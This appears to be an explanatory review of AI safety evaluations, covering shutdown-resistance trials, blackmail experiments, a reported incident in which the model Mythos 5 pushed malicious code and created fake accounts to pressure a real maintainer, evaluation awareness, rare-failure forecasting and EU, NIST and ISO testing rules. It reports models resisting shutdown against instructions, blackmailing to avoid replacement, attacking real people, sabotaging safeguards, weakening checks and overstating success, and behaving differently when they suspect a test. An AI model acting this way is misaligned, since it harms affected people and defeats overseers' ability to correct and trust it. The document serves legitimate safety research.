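The fullest evidence comes from *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), Palisade's journal paper on more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even after an explicit instruction not to. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher Thorstad (2026), reports some of the paper's rates by wording. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72%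 for Grok 4.

| What the prompt said about shutdown | Gemini 2.5 Pro: did not comply at once (Google DeepMind) | Grok 4: resisted (Schlatter and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | 93% | 88–95% |
| Allow it | 16% | 72% |
| Allow it even if this interferes with the task | – | 67% |
| It has priority over every other instruction | 0% | 2% |

The levels in the two columns aren't comparable because the measures differ. On Palisade's looser measure, Gemini complied every time in 2025 when given just the plain instruction. But the rates in both columns fall steeply. Both results in the last row could be right, because DeepMind didn't test Grok 4 and zero failures in 1,000 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

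A one-week project published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, compared the two sets of prompts in Palisade's setup. With Palisade's wording, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, and with wording modelled on DeepMind's it never did. A hundred runs can't rule out a rate of up to 3%, but the result suggests the wording caused most of the difference, rather than some other feature of DeepMind's test.

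Ambiguity explains another finding less well. Schlatter and colleagues moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, and models consistently became less likely to obey it. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority, so the move should have made the instruction's priority clearer. The 97% probably comes from a version with the instruction in the system prompt, since the highest rate Thorstad quotes with the instruction in the user's message is 72%.

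### What the two sides agree on

Both sides now attribute most of the resistance to the models' effort to finish the task rather than to a general drive to survive. Both also accept that the behaviour depends heavily on wording and that this is a practical risk. Google DeepMind describes the risk as accidents in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control*, a fundraising appeal from December 2025, concedes that behavioural research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can do something under certain conditions but not when or why it does. Palisade plans to vary prompts and environments systematically.

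There is still disagreement about whether the plain instruction was unclear. A commenter on DeepMind's post imagined a maths quiz in which you have been told to let anyone who comes for your pen take it, and asked whether you would hide the pen. A member of the DeepMind team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who heard a voice announce that taking the next key would end the game early might well assume the announcement was part of the puzzle.

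Gemini's written reasoning gives the escape room analogy some support. It included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of noncompliant runs without a warning and 89% of those with one, though there were far fewer noncompliant runs with a warning. Palisade's system prompt result supports the critics, because moving a merely unclear instruction to the system prompt, where it has more authority, shouldn't make models less likely to follow it.

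The other disagreement is about what it proves when a model obeys a clear priority. A second commenter argued that the models had worked out that a shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and that the instruction had only outweighed this reasoning. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut a model might find. A member of the team answered that models would be much safer if plain-language limits reliably took precedence, and that the greater danger was a model with lasting goals of its own. These experiments can't test for such goals very well, because the prompt supplied the goal in every version.

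Thorstad considers the findings weak evidence that future models would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The maths task risked no serious harm, and one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance that remained under clear instructions. This is a good objection to a claim about catastrophes, but a company planning to use Grok 4 as an agent would still want to know about the 72%.

Palisade Research has since extended the work to a robot. In February 2026, it reported that in simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

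### Blackmail with and without warnings

Unclear priorities are a less convincing explanation for the blackmail in experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In the best-known experiment, Claude read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In some variations, models used blackmail when they faced replacement but had no conflicting goal. Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour didn't reliably prevent it.

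In an informal rerun of Anthropic's public code, researchers tested further prompt variations on five newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved, even with the original prompts. For the other three, warnings and threats made little difference, but an explicit ranking of goals helped more as it became more specific. Gemini 3 Pro did worst, and its reasoning often treated the scenario as a puzzle and gave excuses for causing harm. When the researchers added a rule against such excuses, its rate of misbehavior fell markedly.

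That last edit blocked a failure the researchers had already seen in the model's reasoning. It shows that detailed instructions can suppress the behaviour, but the earlier prompts may still have been clear about blackmail. The samples were also small, with ten runs for each combination of model, scenario and goal.

Testers can avoid some of this patching by planning the variations in advance. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that differ in the motivation for the research, the type of activity, the threat of replacement and the model's autonomy. This design lets testers see which feature matters without arguing about a single scenario.

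### A replay in which the facts made no difference

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a simulated network, with real internet access. The model tried to get malicious code accepted into an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

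Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated, so clearer information might have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by restarting the task from just before the attack. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. They first replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access responded to all the model's actions.

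With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, as it had without them. Yet when the investigators asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm real people. Adding a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three in 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

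In the shutdown tests, a model had to choose between two orders, and ranking the orders helped. Mythos 5 could state the right conclusion from the facts but still not act on it, so a lack of information doesn't explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made continuing the task acceptable.

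They point out that an instruction about scope would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message, not in a summary. The instruction might have worked better there, though Palisade's results are a reason not to assume so. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that suspected it was in one was right.

Even when the investigators asked the models directly, the result depended on the wording. When asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of seven models said yes in conditions where they frequently attacked. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). The two questions are similar but not quite equivalent, because a model could believe the maintainer was simulated and still expect the malicious code to harm people who use the software.

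### The criticism in "Lessons from a Chimp"

A year before the incident, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the same institute had criticised much of the evidence about misbehaving models. Their paper, *Lessons from a Chimp*, compares research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects relied on impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herbert Terrace went through recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the signs.

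Summerfield and colleagues argue that testers may be prompting models in much the same way. Many experiments give a model one goal, often with orders to achieve it at all costs, and then give it a reason to do something else. Suppose a model is told to recommend dessert A, learns that dessert B is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but they consider it formally equivalent to many reported cases of scheming. On this argument, the shutdown results are alarming mainly because of the story around them.

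They make a related complaint about the blackmail scenario. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. The result shows what a model can do, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would do it in a less contrived situation. They call for control conditions, statistical tests, and systematic changes to how direct, conflicting or ambiguous the instructions are.

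The dessert argument could be tested by replacing the shutdown notice with a harmless interruption, such as a request to switch to a different set of problems, and keeping everything else the same. If models ignored both equally often, the threat of shutdown would have no special effect. Google DeepMind's control moved the shutdown to the end of the task, which removed the conflict but not the threat, so it tested the effect of the conflict instead. Even if the rates matched, a model that ignores a request to stop would be more dangerous than one that ignores advice about dessert.

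Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that a single example is enough when the concern is the worst case. They answer that nobody can distinguish a tendency from an accident without repeating the test, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player cheats. The later shutdown trials largely provide that repetition, although they all use variations on one task.

Another objection is that a model capable of scheming is a risk whether or not it is inclined to scheme. They reply that the risk is smaller when a model is fully compliant, because people can tell it what to do. That is reasonable for a compliant model, but Mythos 5 sometimes continued even after a written ban. A third objection is that scheming can be part of following instructions. They reply that such scheming would be much less worrying and would need a different name.

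The July incident also weakens the complaint about contrived stories, because AISI had set up a test of hacking skill, not a story meant to tempt the model into attacking a stranger. But the incident isn't clear evidence of scheming in the sense Summerfield and colleagues discuss. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably trying to complete the assigned task, though they say this is difficult to establish.

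### A possible test

These cases suggest a way to tell a clarification from a perturbation. Before running the model, a tester could show the original prompt to one group of people and the edited prompt to another. The tester would explain the setting to both groups, without sharing any results, and ask what the model should do.

| Original prompt | Edited prompt | Type of edit | What a change in behaviour means |
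|---|---|---|---|
| Readers agree | Readers agree on the same response | Perturbation | The model is sensitive to wording |
| Readers disagree | Readers agree | Clarification | The original result shows how the model handles ambiguity |
| Readers agree | Readers agree on a different response | New task | The model may be right to change |
| Either | Readers disagree | Unclear | Nothing definite |

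To tell whether a reworded prompt asks a different question, we can check first whether the original prompt had a right answer, and then whether the rewording changed it. Moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt would probably count as a perturbation of the same question, so the drop in obedience counts against the models. DeepMind's explanation of how to comply looks like a clarification, at least under DeepMind's strict measure. Letting a model write freely about politics instead of choosing an option is a new task.

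A warning against blackmail would be a perturbation too, because few readers would have thought blackmail acceptable without it. The 16 facts in the replay would also be perturbations, since the attack was out of scope from the start. Mythos 5 was perfectly stable under those edits, but it behaved wrongly every time. The plain instruction to allow shutdown is the hardest case. Readers might disagree about it, judging by the arguments about the pen and the escape room, but nobody in the dispute appears to have asked a panel.

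### Where the test fails

Readers who disagree about what a prompt means may still agree about what a careful agent would do. Someone unsure whether the shutdown notice was genuine could reasonably think that the model should accept it anyway, because only a few maths problems would go unfinished. Making the priority clearer is a clarification if the tester is asking what the prompt means, but a perturbation if the tester is asking what a careful agent would do. Much of the disagreement between Palisade and DeepMind seems to depend on which question one asks.

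An edit that clarifies a prompt can also hint at what the tester is looking for. A sentence that puts shutdown above "literally any other instruction" settles the priority, but few ordinary prompts contain such a sentence, so its presence is also a hint. Readers might be right to call the edit a clarification even if the improvement came mostly from the hint. Palisade had a similar difficulty with a change that increased resistance. Models resisted shutdown more when Palisade warned them that they would never run again, but Palisade suspected that they recognised the situation as fictional.

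Readers can judge a paragraph, but they would struggle to judge a summary of many hours of hacking. They would also have to ignore anything the model had not seen. For example, the investigators knew that the maintainer was real, whereas Mythos 5 originally had to work this out from scattered evidence.

The test also covers only one edit at a time, so it doesn't account for how the tester found that edit. A tester who tries enough wordings can probably find a clear and reasonable one that removes almost any particular behaviour, and a tester who wants the behaviour back can often find one that restores it. Trying the final wording on other models, as DeepMind did, helps guard against this, and reporting how many wordings were tried first would also help.

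Classifying an edit as a clarification doesn't justify dropping the original prompt from the test. Users often write instructions with gaps and conflicts, and they don't have researchers to fix them. Someone who cares about failures in real use would keep both versions and weight each by how often people write prompts like it.

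## Do tests on typical prompts and stress tests agree?

A stress test uses prompts that someone wrote or selected because they are likely to make a model fail. If the models that do best on stress tests also behave best in ordinary conversations, the choice between stress-test prompts and ordinary ones matters much less, and a tester could use whichever kind takes less effort.

Sheahan and Carroll compared the two kinds of test directly in June 2026. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat conversations, then used GPT-5.4 to flag replies containing any behaviour it judged misaligned. They gave it no list of categories, so a model's score is the share of its replies that GPT-5.4 flagged.

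They compared these scores with published results from Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic. Petri uses one model to invent a situation and talk to the model under test over several turns, to look for serious misbehaviour such as deception or undermining oversight. For the eleven models in both sets of results, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs came out in the same order. Those figures are consistent with one model ranking two places higher in one set than in the other, and eight models keeping the same place.

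### Two explanations for the agreement

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on common failures, such as inventing facts, refusing the wrong requests or going along with users too readily. In that case both tests would mainly measure general quality, and neither ranking would provide much evidence about rare, serious failures.

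The WildChat ranking must depend almost entirely on common failures, because a sample of 10,000 replies will contain few rare ones, if any. Common failures could still be correlated with serious ones, but this test can't measure the serious ones directly.

Petrova and Burden (2026) give some support to the idea of a broad tendency in *Pressure Reveals Character*, which tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others. The exception was self-preservation, where models with higher scores tended to score lower on alignment in general. This is awkward because resistance to shutdown is one of the things people most want a stress test to catch. Because the scenarios put models under deliberate pressure, the results show agreement among stress tests but don't show whether stress tests agree with ordinary chat.

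Release dates could also explain part of the agreement. Sheahan and Carroll found that their scores and Petri's followed similar trends over time. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will look alike even if the two scores are unrelated among models of the same age. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a stricter test of agreement.

The judge, GPT-5.4, may also favour other OpenAI models, which follow similar content policies. When Sheahan and Carroll used OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, only five of 105 pairs of models changed order, but o3 could have the same bias. The match with Petri is somewhat reassuring, since a strong bias towards OpenAI's models would probably have made the two rankings less similar.

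### Same order, different rates

A rank correlation uses only the order of the models. Suppose three models misbehave in 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% of ordinary conversations, and in 5%, 6% and 70% of stress tests. The rank correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the stress-test rates were 0.01%, 0.02% and 0.03%. The ranking can help a customer choose between models, but it can't show whether any of them meets a limit on failures.

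Two sets of prompts can also produce similar overall rankings but disagree about particular behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll ranked five OpenAI models on each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, once with WildChat and once with real ChatGPT traffic. The average rank correlation was only 0.57. Some drop is expected, because five models from one company are harder to separate than 11 from several. But WildChat and ChatGPT traffic are both ordinary conversations, and contrived prompts might agree with either even less. In the study by Williams and colleagues, results on deliberately hard prompts often failed to predict the direction of large changes in real use.

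Rates of misbehaviour vary even among ordinary prompts, so there is no single rate to compare a stress test with. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, a kind of use that WildChat mostly lacks. In the public SWE-chat dataset, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening the checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In sessions from Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups of users may have had different tasks, models and habits, so each pair of figures could be accurate for its own group.

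### From a small sample to the worst prompt

Serious failures may be too rare to show up in any sample of ordinary prompts that is practical to test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict them from prompts that haven't yet caused a failure. Their method relies on the fact that a prompt whose first few replies are harmless can still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability.

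The method has four steps:

1. Draw a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, either by collecting many replies or by calculating the chance of a particular harmful reply from the model's own word probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and fit a curve that shows how the highest one grows with the number of prompts.
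4. Extend the curve to the number of prompts expected in use.

The shape of the curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3 for a chance of one in a thousand and 4 for one in ten thousand. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies it by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is 0.75:

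| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Chance for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% | Forecast |

A tester who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 prompts would very probably see no harmful replies. But the worst of a million prompts is forecast to produce a harmful reply about once in every 18 tries.

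Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was about a factor of 50, so the forecasts outside that range must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to the whole sample.

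Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test that counted any reply containing a key ingredient, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers under 100,000 different system prompts. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but the questions were multiple choice, and the answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

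The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. A forecast for billions of prompts would assume that the same curve continues much further. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, which fails if attackers adapt or users start bringing new kinds of tasks. It therefore links typical prompts to the worst prompts of the same kind, but it can't predict results on a stress test whose scenarios come from a different source.

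### How realistic are the scenarios?

Stress tests and ordinary prompts are more likely to agree if the stress tests resemble real use. To check the resemblance, Petrova and Burden recruited 100 participants with AI experience through Prolific, a company that finds people for research studies and also employs Petrova, Burden, or both. Five participants rated each of 100 scenarios on five scales from 1 to 5.

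| Scale | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Is the user's intent clear? | 4.35 |
| Is it important for AI to handle this well? | 4.23 |
| Does the scenario test the behaviour it claims to test? | 4.17 |
| Does the exchange feel natural? | 3.91 |
| Is it likely in real use? | 3.86 |

Petrova and Burden average all five scales into an "overall realism" score of 4.10, but only the last two are really about realism, and those average 3.9. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower likelihood rating to deliberately hostile scenarios, such as jailbreak attempts. It is hard to know how good 3.9 is without a baseline. Mixing unlabeled real conversations in with the invented ones would provide one.

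In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind tested Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave a coding or research agent some incentive to sabotage its work or its safeguards. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges to misbehave tended to bring the rate close to zero.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the Gram team's own account, explains how they adapted Gram from Petri. Petri's auditor, the model that runs the scenario, tries to bring out misbehaviour, sometimes by writing the beginning of the tested model's reply with misaligned reasoning in it. Gram adds a neutral auditor that only simulates the setting and watches. With an auditor closer to Petri's, the misbehaviour rate rose to as much as 8%. The team also objects to how Petri combines very different scenarios, such as sabotage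 and help with misuse, which fits the suspicion that Petri's overall score doesn't mainly measure the rarest dangers.

In one scenario, Gemini had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that included a recommendation to replace Gemini. An automated investigator rebuilt the scenario and removed one sentence at a time. Removing a sentence about "wiping model weights" lowered the sabotage rate from 6.2% to 0.2%. Removing a description of the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox reduced the rate further.

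This could mean that the original scenario exaggerated the danger, and the team did find that Gemini often played along with situations it took to be fictional. But when a reader asked whether Gram was just measuring trigger phrases, a team member replied that oversensitivity to such phrases is effectively a form of misalignment, because nobody will avoid them all. How much the 6.2% matters in practice depends on how often real documents contain such a sentence.

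The team's companion tests used real coding tasks from Google DeepMind's own safety research, such as reviewing changes to the program that monitors models like the one being tested. No Gemini model schemed when given just the task. When the team added prompts that encouraged the model to be more goal-directed or aware of its situation, but didn't give it a hidden goal, one of three models schemed, under two of the ten prompts. These tests are closer to everyday use than Gram's but cover far fewer situations.

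### When a model recognises the test

A model can recognise a scenario as a test even when people find every sentence in it plausible. This is called evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers could tell test prompts from deployment prompts and correctly labelled existing safety tests as tests.

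A model can suspect that it is being tested even when the prompt is plausible, because some plausible situations are much more common in tests than in real use. Suppose one session in a thousand is a test, and a convenient chance for the model to escape replacement comes up in one test in a hundred but only one real session in a million. Out of a billion sessions, about 10,000 tests and 1,000 real sessions would contain that chance. A model that saw it and weighed the odds correctly would put the probability of being in a test at about 91%, however natural the text was.

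Published rates of evaluation awareness vary with the model and with what the tester counts. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. According to Forkast, the evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned a possible alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. A drop like this could mean that a model recognizes tests less often, or only that it mentions them less often.

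Anthropic also looks for signs of test awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether the choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

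The direction matters because awareness can bias a test either way. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Then:

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and it recognises 40% of its tests. The measured rate would be 3.4% if recognising a test lowers the model's rate of misbehaviour to 1%, and 7% if it raises that rate to 10%. In real use, where the model rarely suspects a test, the rate would be close to 5% in both cases.

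Studies have found that a model's awareness of being tested can make its behaviour better or worse. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that awareness usually made Gemini safer, but that the model sometimes concluded it was meant to demonstrate its skill at deception and misbehaved to pass the test.

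In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong belief about the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its performance substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

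*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that merely announcing a test has no effect. In a quick experiment, peralice added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The two results may be compatible, because the line hints at the test's purpose as well as its existence. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one sentence in one environment.

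It can also be hard to tell whether a model behaves better or is better at recognising tests. When AISI replayed the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a software project, newer Claude models attacked less. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

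### What would show that the tests diverge

The most useful evidence would be a pair of models that rank one way on common failures and the opposite way on serious ones. Suppose model A invents fewer facts than model B and makes fewer mistakes about refusals, but sabotages safeguards more often. A ranking based on ordinary chat would put the more dangerous model first. To find such a pair, researchers could compare models released at about the same time, scoring sabotage, deception and resistance to oversight separately from common failures. If the two rankings still agreed when only the serious behaviours were counted, that would support the idea of a broad tendency towards safety.

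A reversal that appeared only in contrived scenarios would be weak evidence, because role-play or evaluation awareness could cause it. It would be far more convincing if it also appeared in real tasks like those in Google DeepMind's companion tests, or in records of actual use. The same applies if a new release does better than its predecessor on ordinary prompts but worse on serious failures.

The rarer the failures, the more runs are needed to detect a difference between two models. If one model commits sabotage in 1% of test runs and another in 3%, about 800 runs of each would usually be enough. If the rates in real use are one and three in 100,000, researchers would need about 800,000 conversations with each model. *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring of deployed models alongside its fixed tests and adversarial audits.

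## Who can settle a disagreement: laboratories, outside testers, standards and law

More test runs can show which of two models fails more often on a given set of prompts, but someone still has to choose the set. European law, American guidance and international standards mostly leave that choice to whoever builds or tests the model. In practice, the developer usually has the most say.

### What European law requires

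The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its wording on robustness is general. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems should withstand errors, faults and inconsistencies, and providers should guard against attacks such as adversarial examples. A CV full of typos might count as an error, and a CV with hidden instructions to rank the applicant first might count as an attack. But the article doesn't mention prompts, paraphrases or personas, and it sets no minimum number of variants to test.

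The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the EU AI Act doesn't clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 and in the separate rules for general-purpose models.

The Act's definitions of "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" also narrow the choice of prompts somewhat. A system's intended purpose is the use, including the conditions of use, that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both.

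The provider writes the intended purpose, much as the maker of a self-driving car declares the car's domain. But a provider can't exclude dishonest applicants just by saying in the manual that hidden text is forbidden, since it is easy to foresee that someone will try it. It is less clear whether foreseeable misuse includes entering gibberish that only an automated search would find.

The instructions must also state the level of robustness the provider tested the system for, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. A provider that knew its product failed whenever customers put quotation marks around their questions would probably have to say so there.

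None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026) until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards that explain how to comply. Under the Act, a provider that follows an officially published standard can presume that it meets the duties the standard covers. The committee could therefore decide which prompt changes count for most providers.

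### The code for general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information, obtaining access to a model or recalling it. The Commission therefore makes the final decision on these models within the EU, although no text specifies which wordings it should try.

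The code's safety chapter comes closest to naming prompt changes, in an appendix that Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Companies that sign the code must use testing methods that match both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. The appendix lists prompt engineering among the ways to avoid underestimating a model. It combines the view that attackers determine which prompt changes count with the view that real use does, and leaves the developer to work out the actual prompts.

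In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories also accept that they will often have to use at least "the state of the art". Research practice can therefore change what the code requires without an amendment. If most researchers began to vary the system prompt in their tests, a signatory would find it harder to defend testing only one.

Signatories must also let independent outsiders evaluate their models, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* article on Kris Yotam's wiki describes two exemptions. A developer is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, a judgment that depends partly on benchmark results. A developer could therefore avoid outside testing partly because of scores that depend on the choice of prompts.

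### Voluntary guidance and standards

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks. Its practices are voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that variations in prompt format can introduce random or systematic differences into results. The draft also discusses sensitivity analyses and treats measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to go further and recommend repeated runs and tests with prompts reworded to keep the same meaning. Their study of 14 models found that agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing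 out, but failed when someone phrased the same request differently.

A second NIST draft, which opened for comment in August 2026, leaves even more to the tester. ANSI (2026), the American standards organisation, describes it as a structured way for organisations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This suits a hospital and a shop that use the same model differently, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to compare their results.

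The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network's output stays stable over a range of inputs. The user of the standard has to specify that range. For an image, the range could be small changes in the brightness of each pixel, but nobody has an equally exact description of all fair paraphrases of a question. ISO standards bind a company only if a law or contract requires them.

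The consortium MLCommons chooses the prompts for a benchmark that measures resistance to jailbreaks. It applies a range of attack techniques to a system and grades the replies by the same rubric as in its ordinary safety benchmark. The drop in score is called the "Resilience Gap". MLCommons tested 39 models with version 0.5 of the benchmark, and all scored lower under attack than normally.

The gap between a model's normal score and its score under attack can mislead if a reader sees it alone. Suppose model A replies safely to 95% of harmful requests normally and 75% under attack, while model B does so for 50% and 45%. B has the smaller gap but is much less safe in both conditions. MLCommons avoids this problem by publishing both scores. But its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* page doesn't name the systems, so a customer can't use the results to choose a system or challenge a developer's claim.

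Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-message safety benchmarks, including the consortium's, understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

| Text | What it covers | Who chooses the prompts | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors, faults and adversarial examples, but not prompts by name | The provider, perhaps later a standards committee | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
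| EU code, safety chapter | Prompt engineering, as an example | The developer, guided by likely misusers and expected use | No, but signing is one way to meet binding rules |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Prompt format and sensitivity analysis | The tester | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Ranges of inputs in general | The user of the standard | Only through a law or contract |
| MLCommons v0.5 | A set of jailbreak techniques | MLCommons | No |

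### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic argued that laboratories should compare notes because designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom" (quoted in VentureBeat). The exercise revealed many differences between their tests.

To make its comparison with Claude models fairer, OpenAI (2025) left out the developer message, a separate set of instructions that its own models accept and Claude models don't. In one test, the model played a maths tutor who had to guide students without giving away the answer, even when they tried to talk it into doing so. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75. Leaving the message out made the inputs more alike, but the test became less representative of the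 products that companies build on OpenAI's models.

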